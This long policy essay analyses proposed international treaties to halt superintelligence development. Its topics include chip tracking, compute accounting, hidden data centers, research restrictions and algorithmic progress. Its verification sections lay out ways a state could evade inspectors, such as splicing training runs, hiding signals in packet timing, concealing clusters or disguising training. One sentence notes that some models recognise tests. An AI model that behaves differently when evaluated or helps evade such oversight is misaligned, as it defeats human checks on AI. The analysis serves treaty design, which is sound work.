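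Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, argued for a universal treaty that would end existing wars, including civil wars, and stop states from declaring new ones. A separate convention would deal with cyberweapons and AI. They worried that a state might use a superintelligence to conquer the world, or that the superintelligence might go to war for its own ends. They started from Bostrom's rule that people should maximize the chance of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Draper (2020) had already set out this approach in a preprint, *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*.

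A more peaceful world would probably have a less desperate AI race, because each government would have less to fear from coming second. But ending all war is a much bigger task than limiting AI, and a peace treaty alone wouldn't prevent an accident at a company with no military aims. Carayannis and Draper also hoped to prevent a pre-emptive war against a harmless superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would permit an attack on such a project, because they don't believe anyone could know beforehand that it was harmless.

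### Is the price too high?

Many people could die during a halt of several decades if more advanced AI would have cured their diseases. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let people keep today's models and develop specialized medical ones, and it would let the Technical Body exempt safe projects even from the 10²⁴ limit. These exceptions would only partly reduce the loss of life, because a general system that could do scientific research by itself might achieve far more.

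Scher and colleagues reply that nobody would tolerate a 10% chance of extinction from any other technology. The nuclear industry, for example, takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. But in Bostrom's 2026 calculation, which counts only people now alive, a 10% risk is low enough to launch superintelligence at once if safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. The case for waiting also depends on whether the halt would hold, since a treaty that collapsed after ten years might delay the benefits without making AI much safer.

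Some critics of a long halt would prefer to stop later, once the danger is clearer, or to let AI systems do the safety research. Scher and colleagues answer that developers can't tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system, and that waiting would leave more chips to track and perhaps secret government data centers to find. They also argue that early AI systems may not be good enough to solve the safety problem, and that more capable ones may not be trustworthy. These are good reasons not to rely on either plan, but they don't show that a halt must last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that even five years might reduce the risk substantially.

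### Could the halt become permanent?

The draft has no expiry date, and the United States and China would both have to agree to lift the limits, so the halt would continue if either preferred to keep things as they were. Bostrom, who favours short pauses close to the end of development, fears this outcome.

Scher and colleagues intend the halt to end, and the last stage of their gradual route is the safe introduction of superintelligence. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had been solving alignment problems successfully for years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and a cautious project under worldwide monitoring was ready to begin. These conditions are in the accompanying paper but not in the treaty's articles. Negotiators could add them to the treaty, along with regular votes on whether the world had met them. Even then, a government that wanted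 to delay could say that the evidence was too weak.

The research ban might also prolong the halt. Safety researchers need to test their methods on capable systems, and the treaty would stop them from building more capable ones. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, so the effect would depend on how readily the Technical Body granted them.

### Who would hold the power?

The draft requires governments to watch researchers, track chips and approve private companies' work, and an authoritarian government could misuse all these powers. Scher and colleagues admit this but think the present course is worse. They estimate that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control it. They would limit abuse with narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several states.

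That answer is a better argument against doing nothing than for this particular design, because the United States and China could amend the treaty for every member without a vote by the others. They would also receive all the inspection data, including other countries' commercial secrets. A translation company in Brazil would need permission from two foreign governments whose companies might compete with it. The larger council in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft would spread this power more widely, but it would make decisions more slowly and might discourage the two governments whose participation matters most from joining.

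### Could enforcement start a war?

A government might bomb a data center because of mistaken intelligence, or use a supposed superintelligence project as a pretext for weakening a rival. The required public statement and later review would make this more embarrassing, but the attacker would still be the first to judge the evidence. The promise not to retaliate also offers little protection, because states outside the agreement never made it and a member that was already cheating might not keep it.

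Scher and colleagues believe that a credible threat of attack would rarely have to be carried out, and that any attack could be small and precise. They cite the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but those strikes ended the inspections, and a second war followed within a year. The same sequence would be more dangerous with AI if the target had already copied its model weights to another site.

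The threat would also be hardest to carry out against the states most able to build superintelligence. A limited strike on a small country might work, but a strike on an American or Chinese data center would be an attack on a nuclear power. A government would need to be very sure of its evidence and very afraid of superintelligence before it took that risk.

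## Checking a limit on AI training by tracking chips

A limit on the size of training runs works only if inspectors can tell how much computing a developer has done. Chips keep no lasting record of the models they have trained. Most proposals therefore rely on compute accounting, in which inspectors locate a country's AI chips, work out what each group of chips did over a given period, and check that any unexplained time is too short for a forbidden run.

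Suppose a data center runs 10,000 chips for 30 days. Its owner then has to account for 300,000 chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. The owner declares a list of jobs, and inspectors calculate that these would take 240,000 chip-days on well-run machines, which they assume use 40% of their chips' capacity. The other 60,000 may have gone into a secret training run, or the owner's software may have used only 32% of capacity, in which case the declared jobs would have taken all 300,000. Much of the technical research on verification is about how to tell these two explanations apart.

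### How much computing a violation takes

Whether 60,000 unexplained chip-days matter depends on the limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Take a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and spends 40% of that capacity on useful work:

10²⁴ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days

The unexplained time would therefore be enough for two forbidden runs. The table shows how long one run takes on different numbers of chips, assuming each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

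| Chips | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years | 22 kW |
| 100 | 290 days | 140 kW |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1.4 MW |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 14 MW |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 140 MW |

(The estimate by Scher and colleagues of two years for 16 chips implies a speed about two and a half times as high.)

Every run in the table uses the same amount of electricity, about 970 megawatt-hours. The 1,000-chip site is probably the most worrying, because it finishes the run within a month and its chips would cost about $30 million at 2025 prices, which many governments and companies could afford.

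### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes four ways to break a rule on AI training. A developer can falsify the record of a declared computation, or declare a forbidden one and hope nobody notices. It can also run an undeclared computation in a declared data center, or use a data center that inspectors don't know about. A rational cheater will choose whichever is hardest to detect, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part.

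Their working paper for RAND, an American research institute, draws on 18 interviews with experts and has not gone through formal peer review. It proposes six layers of verification, each of which would ideally cover all four kinds of cheating by itself.

| Layer | What it could catch | What inspectors would learn | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on chips | False records, undeclared jobs and, if chips lock themselves, secret data centers | Potentially everything the chip does, unless the system releases only test results | Existing chips are probably too easy to hack |
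| Network taps, which copy data passing between chips | Data traffic that doesn't match the declared jobs | Samples of the data, which a secure computer could analyze for them | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | Computing that the declared jobs don't explain | Little from the sensors, but repeating a job requires its code and data | Researchers still have to solve several technical problems |
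| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee knows about | What employees choose to report, within agreed bounds | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Any violation, through contradictions or slips | Answers to agreed questions | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Any violation, even without the other state's cooperation | Whatever the agencies can obtain | Already exists |

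Chips, network taps and sensors would give the most precise evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade them until research is much further along. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to keep a secret.

The layers are also designed to catch larger violations than those the draft treaty targets. Baker and colleagues want to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for two months provide 120,000 chip-days, enough for about four runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a system that met their standard might miss a single forbidden run.

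### Looking for hidden data centers

Satellites are a useful start because they don't require the other state's permission, but a determined state can hide from them, so they are not one of the six layers. Scher and colleagues borrow a rule from older arms treaties, under which each party may watch the others from a distance and promises not to interfere when they watch it.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 MW if the owner isn't trying to hide them. A site of that size needs large cooling towers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a 2,000-square-metre building looks unusual. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre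 container with ordinary air conditioning.

The 10 MW figure rests on limited evidence from one open research project, in which software for recognizing data centers found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

At 1.4 kW per chip, a 10 MW site would hold about 7,000 chips and finish a forbidden run in four days, so inspectors would have to find it before it started. The 1,000-chip site would take a month but look like an ordinary commercial building. Based on estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the world has between 1,325 and 30,000 known data centers of at least that size. The draft treaties allow 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so inspectors couldn't simply visit every known site.

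Electricity records help a little, because a data center draws a steady load while most buildings use less power at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and a state hiding a data center could refuse to share the records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, as AI training.

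A state that tried to hide a site could probably do so on a larger scale. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden data centers of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that even 100,000 chips could operate under the sea but would be extremely hard to maintain there. A mine with its own power supply would be more practical, and a building that looked like an ordinary factory would be easier still.

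### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centers. These can be almost anywhere, but their chips have to come from a handful of factories.

An inspectorate would enter each new chip in a register at the factory, with its serial number, owner and location. It would then follow the chip through testing and packaging to a declared data center, and eventually confirm its destruction. Inspectors don't need to check every chip. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data center have gone missing, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap:

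1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

To catch dummies, inspectors would also have to test that the chips worked and carried identity marks that were hard to copy.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would add checks on chip buyers and on customers who rent computing power, similar to banks' identity checks. These would work best if the companies shared information, because otherwise, as Ansari points out, a customer could split a large job among several providers.

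Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can yet build a hidden factory for leading AI chips, because the process is too large and complex. Chip manufacturing is concentrated in Taiwan, and only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. If tracking failed, governments could halt chip production.

Chips that companies have already sold are a much bigger problem. The research organization Epoch AI, whose counts Koopmanschap and Barten use, estimates that the world has 20.2 million leading AI chips. It traced 15.7 million of them to an owner but located the data centers of only 15% of the total, although it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

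Many of these chips may belong to small companies with nothing to hide, while others may have been smuggled. A million chips would fill a thousand sites like the one in the example, and a state would need only one such site to cheat. Sales records, building permits and rewards for informants might reveal some of the chips. If every new chip were registered, this search would mainly be necessary when the treaty began. But a state that planned to cheat would hide its chips before signing, much as Syria left part of its chemical arsenal out of its declaration.

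### Inside a declared data center

Inspectors could start visiting known sites almost immediately. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they could count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors also check for hidden rooms by examining a building's design and visiting during construction, as the IAEA does.

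Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Training has a different pattern of power use and network traffic from most other work, and Ansari reports that software trained on such data has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy. But nobody was trying to deceive the software in those cases, and researchers have not systematically tested it against developers who disguise their training as something else.

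Power meters can't count operations either, because a chip may use anything from less than 1% to about 90% of its capacity. A cheat could declare the same job twice, or submit a program full of pointless instructions that it never ran, and use the time for a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors work out how quickly an efficient operator could have done the declared jobs, and question any large difference from the time taken. This might put honest but inefficient operators under suspicion, so inspectors could offer to help them speed up their software.

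Inspectors can also repeat parts of a declared training run. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, which makes the following check possible:

1. The developer sends the saved copies, the training code and the data to a secure facility.
2. Inspectors choose some pairs of consecutive copies at random.
3. For each pair, they start from the earlier copy, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether they arrive at the later copy.

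Random selection reduces the number of checks needed. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing a developer that has falsified one record in a thousand, however many records there are.

Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because chips introduce small random variations. Inspectors have to allow for these without leaving room for fraud. A developer might also splice together pieces of two genuine training runs. Each piece would pass the test, and a random sample would probably miss the false join. Inspectors could counter this by running a quick test on every piece. For instance, a model usually performs especially well on data it has just been trained on, so inspectors can check whether each saved copy does so on the data the developer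 reported. Baker and colleagues say that researchers have done only limited experiments on these defences and that a new trick might defeat them.

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, while a model that answers questions sends out only a little text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The groups could still answer customers' questions, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

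At the speed assumed above, one group of 128 chips would need about 226 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, while 10,000 chips working together would need about three days. The network limit would therefore give inspectors more than seven months to notice a violation, as long as developers didn't find a way to train across slow connections.

### Protecting secrets

Inspectors from a rival country would have reason to copy a company's models and training code. Baker and colleagues would therefore carry out sensitive checks in "trusted clusters", small computing facilities that both sides guard. The inspecting side supplies and runs the computers so that it can trust the results. The developer's side controls the doors and cables to ensure that nothing leaves except an agreed answer, perhaps only "pass" or "fail". It might also search staff on their way out and shield the room against radio signals.

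A one-word answer is enough for a simple test. But an inspector who found something strange would naturally ask more questions, and every answer could reveal a little more of the company's work. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI system might eventually do the investigating, since its owners could wipe its memory afterwards, but both governments would first have to trust it.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would collect evidence without showing inspectors the data. It would sit on every cable between the data center and the outside world and calculate a hash of everything that passed through. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but can't be used to reconstruct it. The inspectors would keep the hashes and leave the data with the developer. Months later, they could pick some of the hashes, and the developer would have to send the matching data to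 a secure facility. If the developer had changed or deleted any of that data, it couldn't produce a match.

A developer could try to hide messages in the timing of the signals or in the technical labels on each data packet, so the device would rewrite both. Glass splitters would let the developer check that the inspectors received only hashes, and neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

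The device would make it hard to smuggle out the results of secret training, but it wouldn't prevent the training itself. That might be enough for a treaty on commercial or military models. For superintelligence, blocking the results from leaving could be too late, because the finished system might already be dangerous inside the data center.

Military secrets pose a different problem, because a weapons laboratory may use AI chips for simulations that it will never show to foreigners. Baker and colleagues list moving such work to ordinary processors as one solution. The laboratory would lose some speed, but inspectors would have no reason to look at its code.

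### Trusting a rival's chips

In principle, security features on the chips could automate much of this work. Secure boot makes a chip start only with approved software, which could then sign a record of every job. A chip could also stop after a set number of operations unless it received a new licence.

Chips could also be used to help verify their own location. A server sends a chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. If it arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 km away, because nothing travels faster than light. But if somebody extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, another machine near the server can answer in its place.

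The extra circuits would take up little room. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks per chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would have at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Making these features trustworthy is much harder. If a Chinese company designed the chips in a Chinese data center, American inspectors would be relying on that company's hardware to report violations accurately. Chinese inspectors would have the same worry about American chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to find deliberate flaws in hardware, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

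Honest manufacturers also leave security flaws in chips by mistake. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in finished chips. Nvidia shipped about four million AI chips for data centers in 2023, and replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

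Ansari argues that inspectors could rely on hardware that can be tampered with if tampering leaves traces, as it does with the IAEA's seals. This seems reasonable where inspections are frequent. But if inspectors came only every two months, they might find a broken seal a month after the 1,000-chip site had finished its training run.

Separate devices attached to existing chips may be a better compromise. Both countries could design them together, keep them simple and take a random sample apart to look for hidden parts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and controls which other chips it can communicate with. If someone opens the case, the device could destroy the chip. It could be ready to fit to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing.

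Any device that can disable a chip raises the same fear of misuse as the switches that Scher and colleagues left out of their draft. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve disabling a chip, but each government would still have to believe that nobody could bypass that requirement.

### Employees who might talk

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named by OpenAI for GPT-4 and 1,254 named by Google for its first Gemini models. Any of these contributors, or the people who build and maintain the data centers, might report a violation.

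A government that is breaking the treaty may monitor its employees' phones and computers. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that relevant staff regularly visit an office that the inspectors guard. If everyone goes and stays equally long, the government can't tell who has told the inspectors something. Inspectors could also show employees the parts of a declaration that concern their work. An engineer who knew nothing of a secret project might still notice that the declared number of chips was wrong.

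Interviews can also expose people who don't intend to reveal anything, since conspirators may struggle to keep their lies consistent. The reliable lie detection that Bostrom hoped for would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing it because governments could abuse it.

Even a large workforce can keep a secret for a long time, as the Soviet germ programme's did. A secret site with 1,000 chips would need far fewer people, and the government could choose them for their loyalty. AI systems may also take over more of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could leak.

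### Years of preparation

Ansari cites an estimate that the on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be in enough chips, for a total of five and a half to eight years. He rates 20 possible mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most, such as meters on chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, are among the least mature.

Real tests have so far been small. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined that used security features on chips to evaluate a model confidentially. The pilot provided useful experience, but the participants were cooperating. The funding Baker and colleagues mention is also modest. Research on devices that attach to chips received $4.1 million in 2024, and funders expected to provide a further $2–10 million for related work in 2025.

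A treaty could not safely come into force and then wait for all of this. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause during which the supply of computing power keeps growing, so that a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frontier. In one of his examples, cooperation remains stable for only 18.9 months, though the figure depends on the example's assumptions. Capping chip production would keep cooperation stable for longer.

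Governments that wanted an agreement before the technology to verify it was ready would have to give inspectors more access. They could let foreign inspectors live near the data centers, count the chips and watch the network connections, and switch off any chips whose work the inspectors couldn't check. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable for the chips that inspectors know about. It would be expensive for honest operators, and it wouldn't stop someone from running a thousand chips that inspectors don't know about in an ordinary-looking building.

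## What chip tracking misses: research, algorithms and copied models

Even if inspectors found every hidden chip, better training methods would gradually weaken a limit on training compute. A state could also get a dangerous model without a large training run, by copying one or getting more capability out of an existing model.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers express this progress as a yearly efficiency gain, the factor by which the computing needed for a given level of capability falls in a year. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on an older estimate of about 3, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). That estimate covers the years 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training. Newer estimates are higher and differ widely.

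Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, they needed models that differed in size but not in method, and they had only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly gain of

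e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The value of *k* is uncertain. The Llama 2 family alone gives a gain of 4, the Llama 3.1 family gives 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 (no gain) to 50. A small change in *k* changes the result a lot, because if extra compute adds little to capability, better methods have to explain more of the improvement.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a simpler method. For each score, it fits a line through the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less compute. The median gain across these lines is 16× a year, and a weighted average is about 60×. The post's best guess is 20×, with an 80% range from 2× to 200×.

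One of the lines implies a gain of nearly 30,000 a year because it starts with Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less. Nobody had improved training methods that much in a week. Excluding Grok 3 and another suspect model lowers the average from about 60 to 44 and leaves the median at 16.

The two estimates also measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catch-up progress, or how little computing power other developers need to match an existing capability. Those developers already know the capability is possible, and they can train on the existing model's answers, which is called distillation. MIRI counted distilled models, which Ho and colleagues left out of their main estimate.

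Rohin Shah, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, criticized MIRI's method as unreliable but agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up progress. His forecast and MIRI's were similar. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, well over the draft treaty's limit. For a model with about the same score a year later, MIRI predicted 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP and Shah predicted 3 × 10²³, both comfortably under the limit.

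### Three years under a fixed limit

The table shows what happens to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP if nobody revises it. The last column is for 16 chips, the largest group that the draft leaves unmonitored. At the start, these chips would need about five years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the speed assumed for the hidden data centers.

| Yearly gain | What 10²⁴ FLOP buys after three years, in FLOP at the start | Compute that matches a 10²⁴ run from the start | Time for 16 chips to do that |
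|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days |
| 6 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 8 days |
| 16 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 11 hours |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic about superintelligence. Catch-up progress depends on someone else having gone first, and nobody would be ahead under a treaty that held. A gain of 16 a year is therefore a better guide to how soon a small group could match today's leading models than to how soon anyone could surpass them.

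Ho and colleagues also estimate what would happen if training compute stopped growing and research continued. Capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, compared with a recent total of 0.55. A compute limit by itself would therefore roughly halve the pace, and developers would make another advance as big as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 in about two years. (The uncertainty is large here too, from 0.1 to 0.5 units.)

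### Would a halt slow the gains?

Supporters of a treaty can reply that these trends come from a world where training runs kept growing and research was not banned. The best evidence for this is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compares the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was about six times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Some of the measured progress may therefore come from applying a few old ideas at larger and larger scale, which a cap on compute would prevent.

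New ideas often need large experiments as well, because many that work in a small test fail in a bigger one. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, developers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the most important past advances.

A ban would also drive people out of the field. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, then with effort at 10%, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would shrink to about 1.2-fold. After three years, the maximum compute allowed would achieve only what 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP achieved at the start.

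That would make erosion manageable, but I would not count on it.

The comparison between the transformer and the LSTM used very small models, so its results for modern ones are extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece that puts the yearly gain at around tenfold, attributes much of it to better training data. It also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A legal ban would not make a secret government project smaller.

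Useful research can also take very little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* reports Peter Barnett's finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10²¹ FLOP, for around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft treaty requires neither approval nor reporting for runs below 10²² FLOP, which is ten times as much.

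A halt would probably slow the gains considerably, mostly by stopping the large experiments. Researchers would still make small discoveries, though more slowly, and a secret project could collect these and test them later on a bigger cluster.

### Why research is hard to verify

AI inspectors can look for chips, as nuclear inspectors look for uranium, but a better training method may be a few lines of code or an idea that one researcher explains to another. Researchers usually keep notes and records of experiments, which a search might find, but they can hide or delete these much more easily than they could hide a data center.

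Forbidden work also overlaps with permitted work. Suppose a hospital engineer training a model to read X-rays discovers how to do it with a tenth of the data. The same method may work for general-purpose models. The engineer did not intend to break any rule, and nobody could have predicted the restricted result from the research plan.

Inspectors have one good opportunity to catch this, because a small team that has found a better method will eventually want a large cluster to use it on, and most large clusters would be monitored. If inspectors check the code of every sizeable run for unfamiliar methods, the team can't use its discovery on those clusters. Software could do most of the checking, so inspectors would see little of the code. None of this helps if the team has a secret data center, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes as the most difficult problem.

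### Watching the researchers

If research leaves few traces, inspectors can track the researchers instead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. Inspectors could track that many people, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. A breakthrough in a different kind of AI might come from someone inspectors weren't tracking.

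The draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers and track where they work. The International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, is a friendlier precedent. Paying AI researchers to do other work might prevent more violations than questioning them.

The draft allows the researcher's own government to supervise an interview to prevent mistreatment, but an engineer in a secret state project is unlikely to confess in front of an official from that state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests neutral locations and guarantees of safety instead.

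Whistleblowers are probably the best source of evidence, because one person can expose a project that no sensor would find. The American financial regulator, the SEC, pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty organization would rarely collect a fine from a government, so its members would have to fund the rewards. Baker and colleagues also warn that a state might block or alter a whistleblower's messages.

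Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and look for unusual hiring or payments for rented chips. They could also run sting operations, for example by pretending to recruit for a secret project. These methods suit large projects better than small ones, and governments may be reluctant to reveal how they got their information.

All of this harms people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a screening test catches 80% of violators and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. If 10 of 10,000 researchers are working on a secret project, the test flags 8 of them and 999 innocent people. Polygraphs could also flag many innocent people. American intelligence agencies require them, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

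A government could also use the treaty as an excuse to monitor dissidents or suppress research it disliked. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges this danger and suggests safeguards, such as requiring an international judge to approve searches. Whistleblower programs are the least intrusive measure, while software that records everything a researcher does at work is among the most intrusive.

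In the United States, restrictions on publishing could also violate the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government went to court to stop *The Progressive* from printing what the magazine presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Nobody knows whether a ban on publishing AI research would survive a constitutional challenge.

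If AI systems take over the research, inspectors will have fewer people to question. But monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than monitoring people, at least where inspectors know which chips the systems run on.

### Models that already exist

A treaty cannot recall model weights once a developer has published them. Governments could make websites remove the files, but they could not find every copy on a private hard drive. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and DeepSeek-R1 are already public, and both exceed the draft's limit for new training.

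How much this matters depends on how far public models trail the best private ones. In June 2026 *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* put the open-source community "perhaps several months behind the frontier". This is a rough judgement about knowledge of methods, not a measurement of models. If public models trail by about as much, keeping the leading companies' work secret would gain only a short delay, and more capable models would become public with each month that passes without a treaty.

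Someone who steals a model's weights needs no training run, so inspectors who accounted for every chip-hour in the thief's country would find nothing wrong. Company security is unlikely to withstand a determined attack by a major state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes keeping a model's weights inside the data center that trained it, under security strong enough to stop insiders. This would take an estimated one to five years, and other countries would have to help guard the building, since the host government might be the thief.

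Controlling the chips that run a stolen model is harder than controlling the chips that train it, because running it takes far fewer. According to the same report, control is possible but very difficult if a model needs more than about 64 leading AI chips to run. If it runs on consumer hardware, control is probably infeasible.

### Getting more from a finished model

Further training can add a lot of capability for little compute. Epoch AI cites estimates that a single technique applied after the initial training usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. It also cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained the equivalent of about 10 times more training compute on some science and mathematics tests. A gain of that size would make gpt-oss-120B perform on such tests as if its training had taken 5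 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft limits further training of old models to 10²³ FLOP, but that may be enough for some of these techniques.

Distillation is another way to stay under the limit. In an early example, researchers made a smaller copy of the language model BERT that kept 97% of its capabilities with 3% of the compute. A developer could use a public model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP to teach a new one trained with less. Distillation mainly spreads capabilities that a larger model already has, so it is more useful for catching up than for reaching superintelligence.

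Using more compute to run a model can also replace some training. MIRI compared two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out about seven and a half months later. The newer model took roughly a tenth of the training compute, which brought it below 10²⁴ FLOP, and still did better on the tests. But it wrote much longer answers and cost more to run. The developer had moved part of the computation from training, which the draft limits, to use, which is mostly unrestricted.

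Inspectors could restrict monitored chips to a list of approved models, or have software search users' requests and the models' answers for forbidden research. But users might disguise their requests, and neither method works on unmonitored chips.

### What lower limits could fix

Regular revision is a reasonable answer to gradual erosion, but the treaty organization won't know how far to lower the limit. If the yearly gain is 6, dividing the limit by 6 every year would keep the permitted capability about constant. Epoch AI's 80% range for the gain runs from 2 to 50, however, so after one year the right limit could be anywhere from 2 × 10²² to 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Testing new models for unexpected improvements would help narrow this range, although the results are less reliable now that some models can recognize a test.

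Revisions can also lower the limit only so far. Offsetting a sixfold gain each year would take it below 10²² FLOP in under three years, and the treaty would start to ban runs that it originally let hobbyists do without permission. The 16-chip limit would have to come down as well, so inspectors would have to find even smaller clusters. Stricter limits at the start would delay these problems but would affect a larger number of harmless projects.

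Changing the compute limits would not help if inspectors learned about a sudden breakthrough too late, or if model weights were already public or stolen. Lower limits on further training would slow the improvement of old models on monitored chips, but they wouldn't stop people from running more copies of those models or running them for longer.

These gaps become much more serious once a public or stolen model can do AI research by itself, because a secret project then needs only chips. Until then, it also needs rare experts, and inspectors can look for either the chips or the experts.

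## What governments have agreed on AI so far

No agreement between governments yet limits the size of training runs or lets foreign inspectors into data centers. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, and their leaders have endorsed human control over some military decisions. Other governments have negotiated a convention on AI and human rights, but it exempts national security.

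### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese leaders held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in November 2023, in Woodside, California. They authorized further talks, held in Geneva in May 2024. Four participants told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security advisor, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap".

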